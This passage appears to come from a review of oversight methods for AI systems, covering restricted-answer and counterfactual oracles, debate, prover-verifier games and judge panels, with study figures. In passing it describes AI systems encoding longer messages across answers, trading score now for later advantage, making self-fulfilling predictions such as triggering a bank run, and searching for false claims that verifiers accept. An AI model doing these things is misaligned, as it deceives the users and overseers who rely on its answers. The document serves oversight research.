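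A choice among eight answers carries three bits, while a paragraph carries hundreds. A system limited to such a choice can't flatter the user, add convincing details or slip in an unrequested suggestion. Each question must be a separate episode with its own reward. Otherwise, the system could have a reason to spread a longer message over many answers, or to accept a poor score now for an advantage later.

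The choice itself can still do harm. If the system is asked which of eight banks will fail, naming one could start a run that ruins that bank, and the system would score well. Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. The system earns a reward only in randomly chosen cases in which nobody sees its answer, so the answer can't influence the event that determines its score.

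Restricting the answers also rules out most of what people ask a chat model. The system can't explain its choice, propose an unlisted option, or write a proof. It is no use for questions whose answers never become known, such as whether a contract is fair, or become known too late for training. A user who asks which of five treatments to try gets an answer that is brief and hard to embellish, but can't check it until the treatment has worked or failed.

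### Judging without known answers

Each method also needs known answers or later events at some stage. The prover-verifier game and the translator use them in every round of training. Debate training doesn't require them, but Kenton and colleagues needed them to confirm that the judge was still reliable. They leave open whether this result extends beyond mathematics.

The experiments on COVID-19 and little-known technologies come closest to testing this, since the judges could not run a program to settle the question. But the researchers had reference answers, and the debaters could draw on well-documented facts. The experiments did not test how people would judge a claim that only the stronger system can assess.

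The guarantee Zhang and colleagues describe holds only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim passes each check, whatever the prover writes. Random checks of a conference schedule have such a limit, but a language model's 90% accuracy on test questions doesn't provide one, because it is an average and a prover can search for false claims that the model accepts.

In the simulations on difficult exam questions, the answers that an AI verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest in some pairings of prover and verifier, but not in others. In two tests where the prover was told to defend wrong answers, the verifier rejected most of them.

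More judges can help if they don't all make the same mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of human judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the judges didn't raise accuracy further. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 18.7% of the time, and the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 25.8% of the time, although with three judges this reversal could be due to chance.

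When a task has no known answers, a developer can at least run the audit that Elasky and colleagues suggest on similar tasks with known answers. The audit measures whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge tests what the critic says. One audit won't be enough as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight game. At a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but all four games did worse as the supervised system became stronger.
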